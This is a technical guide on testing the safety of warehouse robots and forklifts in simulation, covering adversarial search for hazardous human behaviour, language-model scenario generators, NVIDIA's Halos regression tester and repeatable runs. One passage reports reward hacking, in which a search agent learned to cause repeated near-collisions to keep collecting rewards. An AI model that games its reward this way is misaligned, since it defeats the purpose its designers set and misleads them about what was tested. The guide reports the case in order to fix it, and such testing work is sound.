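| Tree search from the start | 10 of 10 (70.0) | 8 of 10 (63.3) | 10 of 10 (34.9) |
| Tree search with commitment | 10 of 10 (49.7) | 9 of 10 (80.4) | 10 of 10 (38.0) |

Overall, random search found the flaw in 14 of 30 runs, and the two tree searches found it in 28 and 29. The advantage over random search is clear, but ten runs per cell are too few to rank the two tree searches. The researchers also picked the worker's starting point for each cell. They reasonably argue that a user would choose a sensible one too, but a user who doesn't know where the flaw is may have to repeat the search from many places, which in a warehouse could mean every shelf end.

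The experiment also assumes that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human behaviour. This holds for the preprogrammed arm, but a learned policy may choose its actions partly at random, in which case a branch that led to a collision once may not do so again.

### Better scores and more realistic mistakes

In the first of two follow-up papers in 2021, Huck and colleagues changed the definition of danger so that contact counted as unsafe only if the estimated collision force exceeded the ISO/TS 15066 limit for that part of the body. They also gave the virtual worker jointed arms that could reach around a fence. They tested six cells with one planted flaw each and allowed up to 320 episodes per run. Random search missed the flaw in 7 of 60 runs, and tree search missed it in one.

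Huck (2024) replayed that one miss in his doctoral thesis, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*. A pressure-sensitive mat protects the front of the cell but not its sides. On the left, the worker can reach a fast part of the robot, and on the right only a slow part near its base. The search found the approach from the right, which scored fairly high, and kept refining it. It was stuck in a local optimum, a case that is more dangerous than similar ones but not the most dangerous overall. The other nine runs used different seeds and found the approach from the left, so repeating a search with several seeds is an easy precaution.

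The thesis also describes a mobile robot on a factory floor, which is closer to the warehouse example. The robot uses ceiling cameras to locate workers and steer around them, and laser scanners at its front and back trigger an emergency stop. The virtual worker learned to wait until the robot was passing and then step into the gap between the two scanner zones.

In one version of this search, the worker earned a reward after every step and learned to cause near-collisions repeatedly, because a real collision would have ended the episode and stopped the rewards. This behavior, called reward hacking, almost disappeared when Huck rewarded the worker only with the episode's highest score.

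The 2020 reward can also score near misses above a collision. If the worker stays 0.3 metres from an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second, the search earns seven rewards of 4.11, which total 28.5 after the final penalty. Touching the same arm on the third motion earns at most 3 × 4.48 = 13.4. The search found the flaws anyway, but a tester who copies the formula should change it so that a collision always earns more than a near miss.

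Real workers sometimes make mistakes in their routines, so Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, searched possible mistakes for dangerous ones. In their example, a worker brings parts to a robot arm and a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. The worker's routine has six steps, each of which is one of four actions (walk to the other station, pick up, wait, put down), so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. Removing the impossible ones, such as those where the worker puts down a part before picking it up, leaves 266.

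The program first simulates the sequences closest to the normal routine, measured by how many steps the worker has left out, added, replaced or swapped. It then takes the riskiest sequences and varies the walking speed and the spot where the worker puts the part. With 500 simulation runs, this method found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 runs, it found no more than random search (16.9 versus 17.2), but its sequences were somewhat more plausible, with an average of 2.6 mistakes each instead of 3.0. The random search also drew only from the 266 possible sequences, so it too benefited from the first filter.

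### Language models that invent scenarios

A tree search can only combine motions that somebody has listed, whereas a language model can suggest what people might be doing in a warehouse, such as sorting parcels or carrying a box between shelves. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in RVSG, a test generator built with the Spanish robot maker PAL Robotics. RVSG uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that processes both images and text.

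RVSG gives the model a labelled map of the simulated warehouse, the robot's route and a requirement that the scenario should violate, such as keeping a safe distance. The model describes a scene, assigns tasks to the people in it and plots their paths from one grid point to the next. After the simulation, it receives the positions and the score and revises the paths, up to four times per scene. It then invents a new scene, using a record of the earlier ones in its prompt to avoid repeating them.

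Wu and colleagues tested a simulated PAL robot on five routes with two simulated people, comparing RVSG with the same model without feedback or memory. When the aim was to violate the distance requirement, RVSG reduced the robot's average distance to the nearest object on every route. On a route that passes close to stacked boxes, this distance fell from 1.95 to 0.39 metres, and collisions with people rose from 0.7 to 8.0. On another route, collisions rose only from 1.2 to 1.3. When the aim was to delay the robot, RVSG lengthened journeys of 20 to 31 seconds by 0.4 to 2.0 seconds. RVSG keeps the best of five versions of each scene, so part of its advantage may come from having more attempts.

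The average distance is also a questionable score. Suppose the nearest person is 3 metres away for 19 seconds and the robot hits them in the twentieth. The average is 2.85 metres. If a person instead walks safely beside the robot at 0.6 metres for all 20 seconds, the search would rank that harmless run as more dangerous than the collision. The smallest distance during the run would be a better score.

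The feedback also made the simulated movements in RVSG's distance tests less varied than the unguided version's on all five routes, although RVSG's descriptions were more varied. According to Wu and colleagues, the unguided version sometimes revealed rare cases that the guided one missed. They suggest combining the two versions and, because the model can hallucinate, having an expert check that the scenes are feasible.

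Hodge and colleagues use smaller language models that run on a single laptop, so a company's safety data never has to leave that machine. One model writes obstacle layouts and a second criticises them, because the researchers had noticed that the first was biased when judging its own work. The robot then attempts each revised layout 50 times. If it succeeds 45 times or fewer, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than three quarters of its targets, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise, the model has to write a layout that differs from recent ones.

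In this experiment, a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning had to visit numbered tiles in the right order in a round room. The obstacles stood still and there were no people, so the results concern navigation failures, not injuries. Each method produced 512 layouts. The robot completed 82.0% of its attempts in random layouts with one to ten obstacles and 79.6% in random layouts with at least five. It completed fewer attempts and collided more often in the layouts from the language models.

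It is unclear how much of this came from clever placement, because the language models usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the highest numbers allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. A fairer comparison would have used random layouts with ten obstacles and twenty tiles.

The models' descriptions were also an unreliable guide to difficulty. A layout with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start caused 144 collisions in 50 attempts. Another was described as blocking the most direct routes, yet the robot completed it all 50 times without a collision. A tester should therefore run such scenarios before deciding which are dangerous.

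### What a search can miss

Huck and colleagues point out that their method can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that the robot is safe, even if a search finds nothing. In the cell with the protruding elbow, the simpler tree search found the flaw in 8 of 10 runs. At that rate, one search has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, and three independent searches have a 0.8% chance of all missing it. But a tester looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know the success rate, which is zero if the search can't simulate the dangerous behaviour. For example, the virtual worker of 2020 can't crouch, so even a million episodes wouldn't reveal that a detector overlooks crouching people.

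Testers can check a search as these researchers did, by planting a flaw. For the warehouse robot, the tester could delay the brake command by half a second in a copy of the software. If the search misses the resulting collisions, then finding no collisions in the real version is only weak evidence that it is safe. If the search finds them, the tester knows that it can detect late braking, though perhaps not other faults.

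The worst behaviour that a search finds may also be one that no person would show. Huck and colleagues removed adaptive stress testing's original reward for likely behaviour because they wanted to find hazards regardless of probability. Their virtual worker can turn by 90 degrees every 0.2 seconds. In the aisle, a search that can choose any distance will soon put the person half a metre in front of a robot moving at full speed. The robot needs 2.1 metres to stop, so the tester learns nothing new about the policy from the collision. The tester could allow only distances above 2.2 metres, or count only collisions that a robot with the intended reaction time would have avoided.

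But she should be careful about dismissing results as unrealistic. A worker who waits for the robot to pass and sets off a moment too early would step into the gap between two scanner zones, even though that scenario sounds contrived.

A score based on distance and speed also misses other kinds of harm. In the second paper of 2021, the risk is zero whenever the robot moves more slowly than a threshold, typically 0.25 metres per second. A heavy robot that presses someone against a shelf at 0.2 metres per second would therefore score zero, although it could crush them. If a robot brakes hard and drops its load on a bystander, the score falls as the robot slows down, just as the load is falling. Huck recommends building the score from the same quantities as the safety requirement and argues that no single score fits every case. For the warehouse robot, the tester could run separate searches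 for collisions, crushing and falling loads, using contact force to score crushing and the tilt of the load to score falling loads.

### From a found hazard to a permanent test

When a search finds a dangerous scenario, an engineer first has to decide whether it could really happen. The program by Huck and colleagues logs the estimated force, the body part involved and the sequence of motions so that the engineer can replay the run. Some scenarios will result from errors in the model. For example, their program ignores the direction of movement, so it can raise an alarm when the arm is moving away from the worker.

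If the danger is real, it belongs in the risk assessment. In the invented example above, the new entry might be that the robot can speed up and hit a person who pauses behind a shelf post. The team rates its severity and exposure like any other entry, then uses HAZOP or STPA to look for related cases, such as a person briefly hidden by a pallet truck or a pillar. Hodge and colleagues propose a "hazard discovery report" that lists the layout, the condition that triggered the failure, the weakness it exposed and the resulting behaviour. In ISO 21448 terms, the scenario has moved from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe. It becomes known and safe only after the engineers have dealt with it and shown that the remedy works.

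Developers might lower the robot's speed at shelf ends or retrain the policy with examples of people who pause. They then rerun the scenario and search again, because the 2020 program stops at the first hazard it finds and others may remain. Hodge and colleagues likewise suggest retesting a retrained policy on both the old difficult layouts and new ones.

The scenario then becomes a permanent regression test, stored with its seed, pass criterion and risk assessment entry number. A few similar scenarios are worth storing too, such as pauses of 0.6 and 1.0 seconds alongside the original 0.8, because a retrained robot may pass the exact case the search found but fail a very similar one.

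Triggering an event at a fixed time can make the test easier for a slower version of the robot. Suppose the file makes the person step out after 4.0 seconds, when the old version, driving at 1.5 metres per second, was 3.0 metres away. A new version driving at 1.4 metres per second has covered 0.4 metres less by then, so the person appears 3.4 metres away, and the robot may pass only because of the extra distance. The tester can prevent this by making the person step out when the robot reaches a certain point in the aisle.

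Even a large collection of stored scenarios can't replace a new search, because the earlier search found them by adapting to the weaknesses of one model version, and the next version may have different ones. A practical approach is to run the stored scenarios after every retraining and a new search, with several seeds, on each release candidate.

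## Setting up the simulated test and deciding what counts as a failure

A stored scenario fixes what happens around the robot, but the tester still has to decide which parts of the robot's software to run and what result counts as unsafe. She should decide both before the first run, because if she chooses a pass criterion after seeing the results, she will be tempted to pick one that the robot meets.

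### Real software in a simulated aisle

The test should use the same software that will run in the warehouse, with the same weights and settings. The simulator replaces the physical parts. It produces the camera images, moves the person and calculates how the wheels respond to a command.

Any further shortcut removes a possible failure from the test. For example, the tester could save computing time by giving the navigation software the person's true position instead of camera images. The runs would still show whether the robot brakes correctly for a person it knows about. But they would not reveal that a new detector overlooks dark coats, because none of the 405 runs would use the detector.

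The record of the run should include any ground truth the pass criterion needs, because the robot's own log may be missing it. If the detector failed to detect a person throughout the run, that person won't be in the log, and a program that searches the log for close approaches will miss any that involved them.

### Writing the pass criterion

A usable rule for the aisle is that the robot must not touch the person while the robot is moving. A rule against any contact would fail every run that continued long enough, because the simulated person keeps walking and eventually bumps into the robot, even if it stopped in good time.

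A distance rule, such as the first section's requirement that the robot stop at least 0.5 metres from the person, is stricter than a contact rule. A robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds fails 27 of the 405 runs under the contact rule and 81 under the distance rule. At the highest speeds, the distance separating passes from failures increases from 2.1 metres under the contact rule to 2.6 metres under the distance rule, so the test distances of 2.0 and 2.2 metres no longer lie on either side of it. The tester should therefore choose the failure criterion before choosing the test distances.

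For jobs that involve contact, such as a robot arm handing a part to a worker, the failure criterion is a force limit for each part of the body, like the ISO/TS 15066 limits that Huck and colleagues used. Checking against these limits is only as accurate as the simulator's calculation of the impact. The aisle robot has no reason to touch anyone, so a rule against contact is simpler and safer.

As the grid showed, a slow reaction leads to contact only if the person appears close enough. A separate limit on the delay between the person becoming visible and the brake command, such as 0.3 seconds, would catch slow reactions at any distance. The tester also has to define "visible", perhaps as half the person's body being in the camera's view, because no detector can recognise a person from a sleeve alone.

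A robot that never moves would satisfy all of these rules. The test set therefore also needs runs in which nobody steps out and the robot has to drive through without braking. Unnecessary stops mostly waste time, but they can also throw a load off the robot, and staff who lose patience with them may switch the protection off.

Finally, a run can be invalid. If the simulated camera freezes, the tester should find out why. A crash in the robot's own software is a failure. Otherwise, she should repeat the run and not count the frozen one as a pass or a failure.

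### A forklift in a trailer

NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety blueprint shows how such choices work in a complete tool. It is reference software that monitors robots and workers through cameras mounted in the building. Version 1.3 added a regression tester, which is still a preview, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The company warns against using some features of this early-access release in production. It last updated the documentation on 8 August 2026 (NVIDIA, *Reference*, 2026).

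The test case is automated trailer loading. An autonomous forklift carries pallets between a loading dock and a trailer while people walk nearby. According to NVIDIA, the forklift's own sensors can misclassify the trailer's walls and cargo as obstacles, which makes it slow to a crawl or stop. The blueprint lets the forklift work faster inside the trailer as long as the cameras detect no people.

The system chooses between MUTE, which allows operation, and UNMUTE, which withdraws permission and raises an alarm. The reference code in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* selects MUTE only if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero, and nobody is in the work zone in front of it.

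The term "muting" comes from industrial safety. ABB, a maker of industrial controllers, defines it as "the intended suppression of the safety function". In this application, MUTE and UNMUTE roughly mean "safety off" and "safety on", because NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* describes turning off the forklift's safety function as it enters an empty trailer. NVIDIA's *SIL Overview*, however, advises against reading the names that way. A wrong MUTE could leave a forklift moving at higher speed near a person without its usual protection, while a wrong UNMUTE mainly causes delay.

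According to NVIDIA's technical documentation, the system only raises an alarm or signals all clear, and the integrator (the company installing it) has to act on that decision. The system therefore does not stop the forklift itself. On its marketing page *Robot Safety*, NVIDIA claims that the software interacts with the robot "to slow or stop" when something enters a protected area. Both descriptions can be true if the alarm reactivates the forklift's own protection, which then stops it. Even a perfect test score is no evidence that the alarm will lead the forklift to stop.

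The production software for perception, decisions and communication runs unchanged in the test. Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, simulates a 20-by-20-metre warehouse, the forklift, three walking people and the images from three cameras. NVIDIA added the tester because, as its *Closed-Loop Testing* puts it, getting all this to work "tells you it runs, not that it is right". The tester doesn't yet score runs on the computer that would be installed at the site.

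The simulated forklift follows a fixed path regardless of the safety decision, according to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*. The decision only changes an indicator light in the scene. NVIDIA calls this closed-loop testing, but by the definition in the first section, the loop is open at the forklift. The fixed path has the advantage of testing every software version on the same movements. However, a run can't show whether the forklift would have hit anyone, so the method would not suit the aisle robot.

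### Recording the decision beside the truth

The simulator tracks everyone's true position, so a program can calculate the correct decision for every moment without anyone labelling video by hand. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes a recorder that stores these positions and the system's actual decision on one timeline, 30 times per second. The program then compares the correct and actual decisions frame by frame.

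It also cuts the recording wherever the forklift crosses the line at the trailer's entrance, so the forklift is inside the trailer in every second clip. Clips last about 40 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, so a five-minute recording gives roughly seven. A clip gets PASS if the decision was correct in at least 95% of its frames, NEAR if it was correct in at least 80% but less than 95%, and FAIL if it was correct in less than 80%.

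The ground truth calculated by the simulator can still be wrong. The simulator counts the forklift as inside the trailer when its centre crosses the line, but the perception software uses the edge of the detected box. NVIDIA's *Interpreting the Report* says the software therefore registers entry about 2 seconds late and exit about 1.5 seconds early, and tells users not to treat these differences as faults. NVIDIA's description of MUTE requires the forklift to be "fully inside" the trailer, so during those seconds the perception software seems to be right and the ground truth wrong. A tester should check a few clips by eye before trusting automatically calculated ground truth.

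### What a score of 95% allows

A 40-second clip at 30 frames per second has 1,200 frames. If the clip needs 95% agreement to pass, it can pass with 60 wrong frames, which last 2 seconds if they are consecutive. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. The work zone is 4.7 metres deep, so someone who enters at its far edge could get two thirds of the way to the trailer while the system still allows operation.

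The percentage also treats both kinds of error alike. NVIDIA therefore reports a separate score for the dangerous kind, "Unmute correct", which is the share of frames requiring UNMUTE in which the system chose it. NVIDIA considers a score of at least 95% healthy, along with a delay of no more than 1 second before the alarm and 5 seconds before the all-clear.

Four invented clips show why a tester needs all of these numbers. The forklift is in the trailer throughout each of them.

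- **A:** A worker enters the zone 4 seconds before the end, and the system notices after 2 seconds.
- **B:** A worker is in the zone for all 40 seconds, and the system notices after 2 seconds.
- **C:** A worker is in the zone for all 40 seconds. The system notices after 0.5 seconds but later loses sight of them and returns to MUTE for 1.5 seconds.
- **D:** Nobody is near. The system switches to MUTE 2 seconds late and back to UNMUTE 1.5 seconds early, because of the different entry lines.

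| Clip | Agreement | Verdict | Unmute correct | Delay before the alarm | Longest wrong MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | PASS | 50% | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| B | 95% | PASS | 95% | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| C | 95% | PASS | 95% | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| D | 91% | NEAR | not applicable | none | none |

Every clip passes except the harmless one. Unmute correct reveals the problem in A but not in B, where the same 2 seconds are a small share of a long visit. The delay reveals the problem in B but not in C, where the system detected the worker promptly and then stopped detecting them. To find the problem in C, the tester has to read the list of mismatches in the clip's detailed report, which includes every mismatch lasting at least half a second.

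A better criterion for this hazard would limit the longest continuous period of wrong MUTE. With a limit of 1 second, a person who enters at the far edge has walked 1.6 metres when the alarm comes and needs another 1.9 seconds to reach the trailer. The tester would have to show that the forklift can stop within that time. Someone who enters from the side may already be closer to the trailer, so the tester should repeat the calculation for each way into the zone.

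NVIDIA describes its ranges as "operational guidance for reading a run, not acceptance criteria", but the same documentation presents the tester as a way to block faulty software changes automatically. By NVIDIA's guidance, roughly 70% of the clips in a healthy run are rated PASS. The longest recommended set of runs produces about 66 clips, so around 20 could get another result without the set looking unusual.

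The tool also writes a file of failures for automatic checks to read. It contains the FAIL clips and clips the program could not analyse, but no NEAR clips. If a server accepts every change that leaves this file empty, it will accept a change that produces a clip with 80% agreement. That allows 240 wrong frames, or 8 seconds, in which a person can walk 12.8 metres.

Even full agreement would only show that the decision follows the rule. If the work zone is too small, the ground truth and the system's decision will both be MUTE for a worker just outside it, and the score will be 100%. Another NVIDIA reference application, which the tester doesn't cover, orders an emergency stop when a person comes within 1 metre of a humanoid robot and a slowdown within 2 metres. At full speed, the warehouse robot and a person walking toward it would get 0.93 metres closer during the robot's reaction time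 alone. If a test used the 1-metre threshold for the warehouse robot and scored only whether the stop command came on time, the robot could pass and still hit the person.

### Scoring the perception separately

A correct decision can rest on faulty perception. Suppose the detector misses a worker in the zone but mistakes a pallet for a person. The system outputs UNMUTE and receives the full score, although it would have output MUTE without the pallet.

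NVIDIA's tester therefore has a second set of scores when the system uses 3D perception. These scores compare detected positions with true ones, separately for people and forklifts. One is the share of frames in which the software missed an object, and another is the share in which it detected the object but lost track of its identity. Someone who retrains only the detector would check these scores first, since they may reveal a drop in performance before any decision changes.

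The comparison also helps to explain a wrong decision. NVIDIA's *Debug Viewer* describes a tool that plays the video next to the true positions, the perception events and the decision. If the perception software reported the worker but the system stayed at MUTE, the fault is probably in the decision logic. If the perception software reported nobody, the fault is more likely in the detector or the tracking software.

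But the perception scoring is lenient in places. A detection counts as a match if it is within 1.5 metres of the true position. That is almost a third of the work zone's depth, so a worker just inside the zone could appear to be well outside it. For the event "person enters the work zone", the tester accepts a report up to 3 seconds early or late, and in 3 seconds a person can walk 4.8 metres, which is more than the zone's depth. The tool does list the delays, and for single clips it also gives detection rates at 0.5 and 1.0 metres.

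A bigger problem is how the tool decides which misses to count. It excludes places the cameras can't see, which is fair, but it infers these places from where detections occurred. If a retrained detector stops detecting objects in one corner, the tool may treat that corner as out of view and stop counting the misses there. The new version could then score better than the old one. NVIDIA mentions this effect for forklifts deep in the trailer and recommends checking the raw detection rate as well. When comparing versions, a tester should define the visible area from the camera positions, not from detections, and use the same area for both versions.

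### Five scenarios without a published risk assessment

NVIDIA's *Test Scenarios* describes the five scenarios that come with the tester, which differ only in how the three people move. A program generated each person's path from random points, with settings such as the probability that a point lies inside the work zone.

| Scenario | Full length | How the people move | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
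| in-roi | 5 min | Always inside the zone | An alarm that does not stay on |
| psf-edge | 5 min | On the edge of the zone | Decisions that flicker |
| psf-clear | 5 min | Clearly inside or outside | Errors that have nothing to do with the edge |
| balanced | 10 min | Mixed | General problems |
| fast | 20 min | Rarely standing still | Errors that build up over time |

Pairing psf-edge with psf-clear is a good idea because if a version fails only at the edge, the tester knows where to look for the cause. In the in-roi scenario, UNMUTE is the correct answer throughout, so a system with dead perception that never leaves UNMUTE would score 100%. The tool tries to detect dead perception and prints a warning, and NVIDIA cautions that clips in which MUTE is never the correct answer inflate the overall score.

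NVIDIA explains the five scenarios by the part of the decision they put under stress and doesn't link them to hazards. Neither their description nor the documentation's table of contents mentions a risk assessment. NVIDIA reports that TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. That inspection may well have involved a hazard analysis, but an outsider can't use it to check which hazards the scenarios cover.

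Working backwards from the hazards reveals gaps in the five scenarios. None focuses on a worker inside the trailer, although the decision rule counts people there and a forklift in the entrance would block their way out. The lighting, the cameras and the forklift's route are the same in all five. The system is designed for a single forklift, and NVIDIA warns that a second one in the area could disrupt safe operation.

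According to the release notes, version 1.3 includes a preview monitor that checks whether the perception data is sound. If the monitor reports a fault, the decision software logs new events but no longer acts on them, and NVIDIA notes that the monitor does not command a safe state. A tester could also trigger this fault while the system is at MUTE, then send a worker into the zone to see whether another safeguard raises the alarm.

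### When a known failure is excusable

NVIDIA documents a fault in the Safety Core, the part of the software that makes the decision. During long runs, a counter drifts from its correct value. Typically, clips fail while the forklift is in the trailer and pass while it is outside, and the system reports MUTE when the correct share of MUTE is 0%. The drift carries over between runs, so the testing scripts restart the software before each scenario. NVIDIA says a fix is planned and advises users to restart the software, note the occurrence and not open a new bug report each time.

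The documentation is inconsistent about the direction of the error. The page on reading results describes a low Unmute correct score, which is the dangerous direction, while NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* describes a low Mute correct score, which means false alarms. NVIDIA does not say which counter drifts, but one guess is the count of people in the trailer. It could produce both errors because the reference code adds one for each entry and subtracts one for each exit. If the cameras miss an entry, the count stays at zero with somebody inside, and if they miss an exit, it stays at one after the person has left and the alarm continues. A single missed event could therefore affect decisions long afterwards.

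Excusing a known failure is sound when the test equipment caused it. For example, the simulator's video streams sometimes stop, and the installed system won't contain those streams. Keeping one bug report open instead of filing fifty can also make sense, provided somebody counts the occurrences, links the report to the hazard and treats it as a reason not to release. NVIDIA's advice is reasonable if it means only this.

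However, the drift is in production software. A warehouse would not restart its safety system every few minutes, so the restarts make the test easier than real use. The fast scenario is meant to reveal accumulated errors, but it lasts only 5 minutes by default and 20 at most, while a shift lasts eight hours. A tester should add a run that lasts a whole shift without a restart and record how many seconds of wrong MUTE occur in each hour. This run will probably fail until the fix arrives, and the results should still show the failure.

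The pattern is also a poor way to recognise the drift. The rule allows MUTE only while the forklift is in the trailer, so a detector that misses people can cause a wrong MUTE only in clips where the forklift is there. A retrained detector that overlooks workers in dark coats could therefore produce the same alternation of failures and passes, and a tester following the advice might mistake the new fault for the known one.

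To tell them apart, she can restart the software and repeat the scenario. The drift should disappear at first, but the faulty detector will keep missing the same workers. She can also check whether the perception software reported the worker in the failed clip. She should excuse a failure only after such a check, and only for the version she checked.

### The claim of identical results

NVIDIA claims that the same simulation "produces identical results every time". The people's planned paths are the same in each run of a scenario. Since version 1.3, the forklift has corrected its position as it drives, so it no longer drifts off its route during long runs. Both features make the inputs more similar across runs, but they don't guarantee the same decisions.

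NVIDIA's own documentation gives reasons besides the drift to doubt the claim. NVIDIA recommends a warm-up of about 30 seconds because the first clip after a cold start can be an outlier, and it lists faults in which a video stream stops without warning or one camera stays at zero frames per second. The pages on the tester contain no results from repeated runs that would support the claim.

A tester can check how much the results vary by running the balanced scenario ten times on an unchanged version and comparing the longest wrong MUTE in each run. If the values range from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, the same version would pass a 1-second limit in some runs and fail it in others.

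## Making simulated runs repeatable

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the software or the test. Flaky tests are also common outside robotics. In *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran automatically generated tests of 36 web services 100 times on each of two computers and found flaky tests for 31 of the services. For several services, the failure rate differed noticeably between the computers.

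If a retrained robot hits a person in a scenario that the old version passed, the new weights could be the cause, or the old version might also have failed on another run. To tell which, the tester needs to know how much the results vary when the same version repeats the same scenario.

### Three kinds of replay

Testers use "replay" for log replay, deterministic reruns and restarts from a saved state. These procedures support different conclusions.

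Log replay, in which the recorded data doesn't react to the model, is valid for a new version only until that version would act differently from the one that was driving during the recording. Suppose the old version was driving when the warehouse made a recording. The person appears 3.0 metres away and walks toward the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and has the stronger brakes from the grid example. The old version brakes after 0.3 seconds, but in a closed-loop run the retrained version would brake only after 0.9 seconds.

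| Time | Recording of the old version | Closed-loop run of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 3.00 m apart, robot at 1.5 m/s | 3.00 m apart, robot at 1.5 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 2.07 m apart, robot starts to brake | 2.07 m apart, robot drives on |
| 0.5 s | 1.51 m apart, robot at 0.9 m/s | 1.45 m apart, robot at 1.5 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 0.90 m apart, robot has stopped | 0.52 m apart, robot at 1.5 m/s |
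| 0.97 s | 0.62 m apart, robot has stopped | Contact at about 1.3 m/s |

Up to 0.3 seconds, the recorded images are what the new model would have received, so the missing brake command at that moment is valid evidence against it. Every later image was recorded after the robot had started to brake. The new model never receives an image of the person taken from half a metre away with the robot at full speed, so the collision can't appear in the results.

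The tester can use log replay to check detection, measure how long a detector takes, and find the first moment when two versions disagree. She can then build a closed-loop scenario around that moment.

A deterministic rerun repeats a closed-loop run from the same starting state and random seeds, and produces the same result. An engineer can therefore add logging and observe the same failure again. She can also run another model version from the same start, and the two runs will diverge, as they should, once the robot acts differently.

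A restart loads a state that the simulator saved in the middle of a run. If the robot drives for 40 seconds before anyone steps out, restarting just before that moment saves most of the computing time. But the saved state has to include speeds, messages in transit, the current position in each random number sequence and everything the robot's software remembers. If it leaves out the list of people the robot is tracking, the robot may brake late for someone it had already detected. The new version might also never have got into the saved situation, for example because it slows down earlier. A restart therefore tests how a version responds to a situation, but not how often it gets into one. (NVIDIA's restarts, described in the last section, instead clear the software's memory.)

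### Why two runs differ

A simulator may deliberately vary some details, using random numbers to choose how long a person pauses or how much noise a sensor has. A fixed seed makes these numbers the same in every run. Setting one takes almost no computing time, but the tester has to find every random number generator, because the simulator, the robot's software and their libraries may each have their own. Other variation is unintended. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that a simulated pedestrian's route search can find two equally good routes and may choose between them based on the order in which the program stored them. The person in the aisle might therefore pass a pallet on the left in one run and on the right in the next.

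Variable time steps also make runs differ. A simulator calculates motion in small steps, and game engines often match the length of each step to the time the computer needed for the last image, so the result depends on how busy the computer is. In the example above, the exact braking distance is 0.375 metres. A simple method that lowers the speed and then moves the robot at each step gives 0.34 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and 0.30 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. A fixed step removes this variation. Shorter steps are more accurate, but the simulation takes longer.

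The robot's software usually consists of several programs that exchange messages, for example a detector that reports people to a driving program. If the simulator doesn't wait for them, a busy computer may deliver the detector's report one or two steps later than usual. Running everything in lockstep prevents this, because simulated time doesn't advance until every program has responded.

Lockstep makes runs slower and can hide the hazard. Simulated time stops while the detector computes, so a detector that takes 0.9 seconds on the real robot appears to return its result instantly. The tester should measure the delay on the robot's own computer and add it in simulated time. She also has to check that no program uses the real clock. Suppose the robot is programmed to stop tracking a person it hasn't detected for half a second. If the computer takes 10 seconds to simulate one second, half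 a second on the real clock is only 0.05 seconds in the simulation, so a program using the real clock would stop tracking the person ten times too early.

Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to calculate with decimal numbers, is blamed for more of the differences between runs than it causes. It rounds results, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. As Chance and colleagues explain, the rounding is repeatable as long as the program, the hardware, the settings and the order of operations stay the same. The tester can keep the first three constant by using one build on one type of computer, but then she can't spread the runs over whatever machines are free.

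When several processor cores calculate the forces between objects, they may finish in a different order on each run. The forces are then added in a different order, which can change how the total is rounded. Calculating the physics on a single core avoids this but is slower. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow after a collision or when a value lies close to a threshold. For example, if a detector reports a person only when the score is above 0.5, a change from 0.4999 to 0.5001 is enough to make it report one.

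Rendering can make runs differ when a robot uses cameras. A game engine may load the surface details of a shelf gradually, so the first images are blurred in one run and sharp in another. The tester can wait until everything has loaded and keep the weather, lighting and reflections the same across runs, but this adds time to every run. Switching the images off would be faster, but it would remove the detector from the test.

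The robot's neural network can also give slightly different outputs for the same image depending on how many images the graphics processor (GPU) handles at once (the batch size). For a different batch size, the software may use a calculation method that adds the numbers in a different order. A tester who runs sixteen simulations in parallel and sends their images to the network together may therefore get different results than the robot does when it processes one image at a time. She should use the robot's batch size, even though this uses less of the GPU's capacity. The deterministic settings in machine-learning libraries can help with other GPU effects, though they usually slow the software down, but they don't make results the same for different batch sizes.

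Finally, some policies choose their actions partly at random. A fixed random seed makes these choices repeatable. The tester could instead make the policy always pick its most likely action, but if the robot in the warehouse picks at random, she would be testing a different system.

### Separate random numbers for the person and the policy

Even with a fixed seed, two policy versions can face different conditions if the policy and the simulator share one random number generator. Suppose the generator's first three numbers are 0.42, 0.15 and 0.87. The old policy uses the first number for its first action, and the simulator uses the second to decide how long the person pauses behind the shelf post. With a maximum pause of one second, the person pauses for 0.15 seconds. The new policy uses two numbers for its first action, so the simulator uses the third, and the person pauses for 0.87 seconds.

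In the earlier search example, a pause of 0.8 seconds led to a collision. A longer pause may therefore make the new version fail where the old one passed, even with the same seed, although the old version would also have failed with that pause.

The remedy is to give the policy, the person and each sensor its own random number generator and seed. Choosing the person's pause, speed and clothing before the run starts is even safer. Sensor noise can depend on the seed and the image number, so that image 100 has the same noise in both runs even if one version requested more images before it. This takes some programming but hardly any computing time.

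### What researchers measured in driving simulators

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. Chance and colleagues tested version 0.9.6, which is now long out of date, using a fixed time step. They ran six tests 1,000 times each, with cars and pedestrians following scripted paths at a T-junction. They accepted deviations in position of up to 1 centimetre between runs. Tests with only pedestrians stayed far below that limit, but the deviation reached 59 centimetres when a car hit a pedestrian. Another car, not involved in the collision, began to deviate about five seconds later.

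The deviation stayed just under 1 centimetre when the researchers ignored everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at or below 75%. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the deviation on a busy computer but didn't eliminate it. In their earlier trials, none of Unreal Engine's determinism settings made a significant difference.

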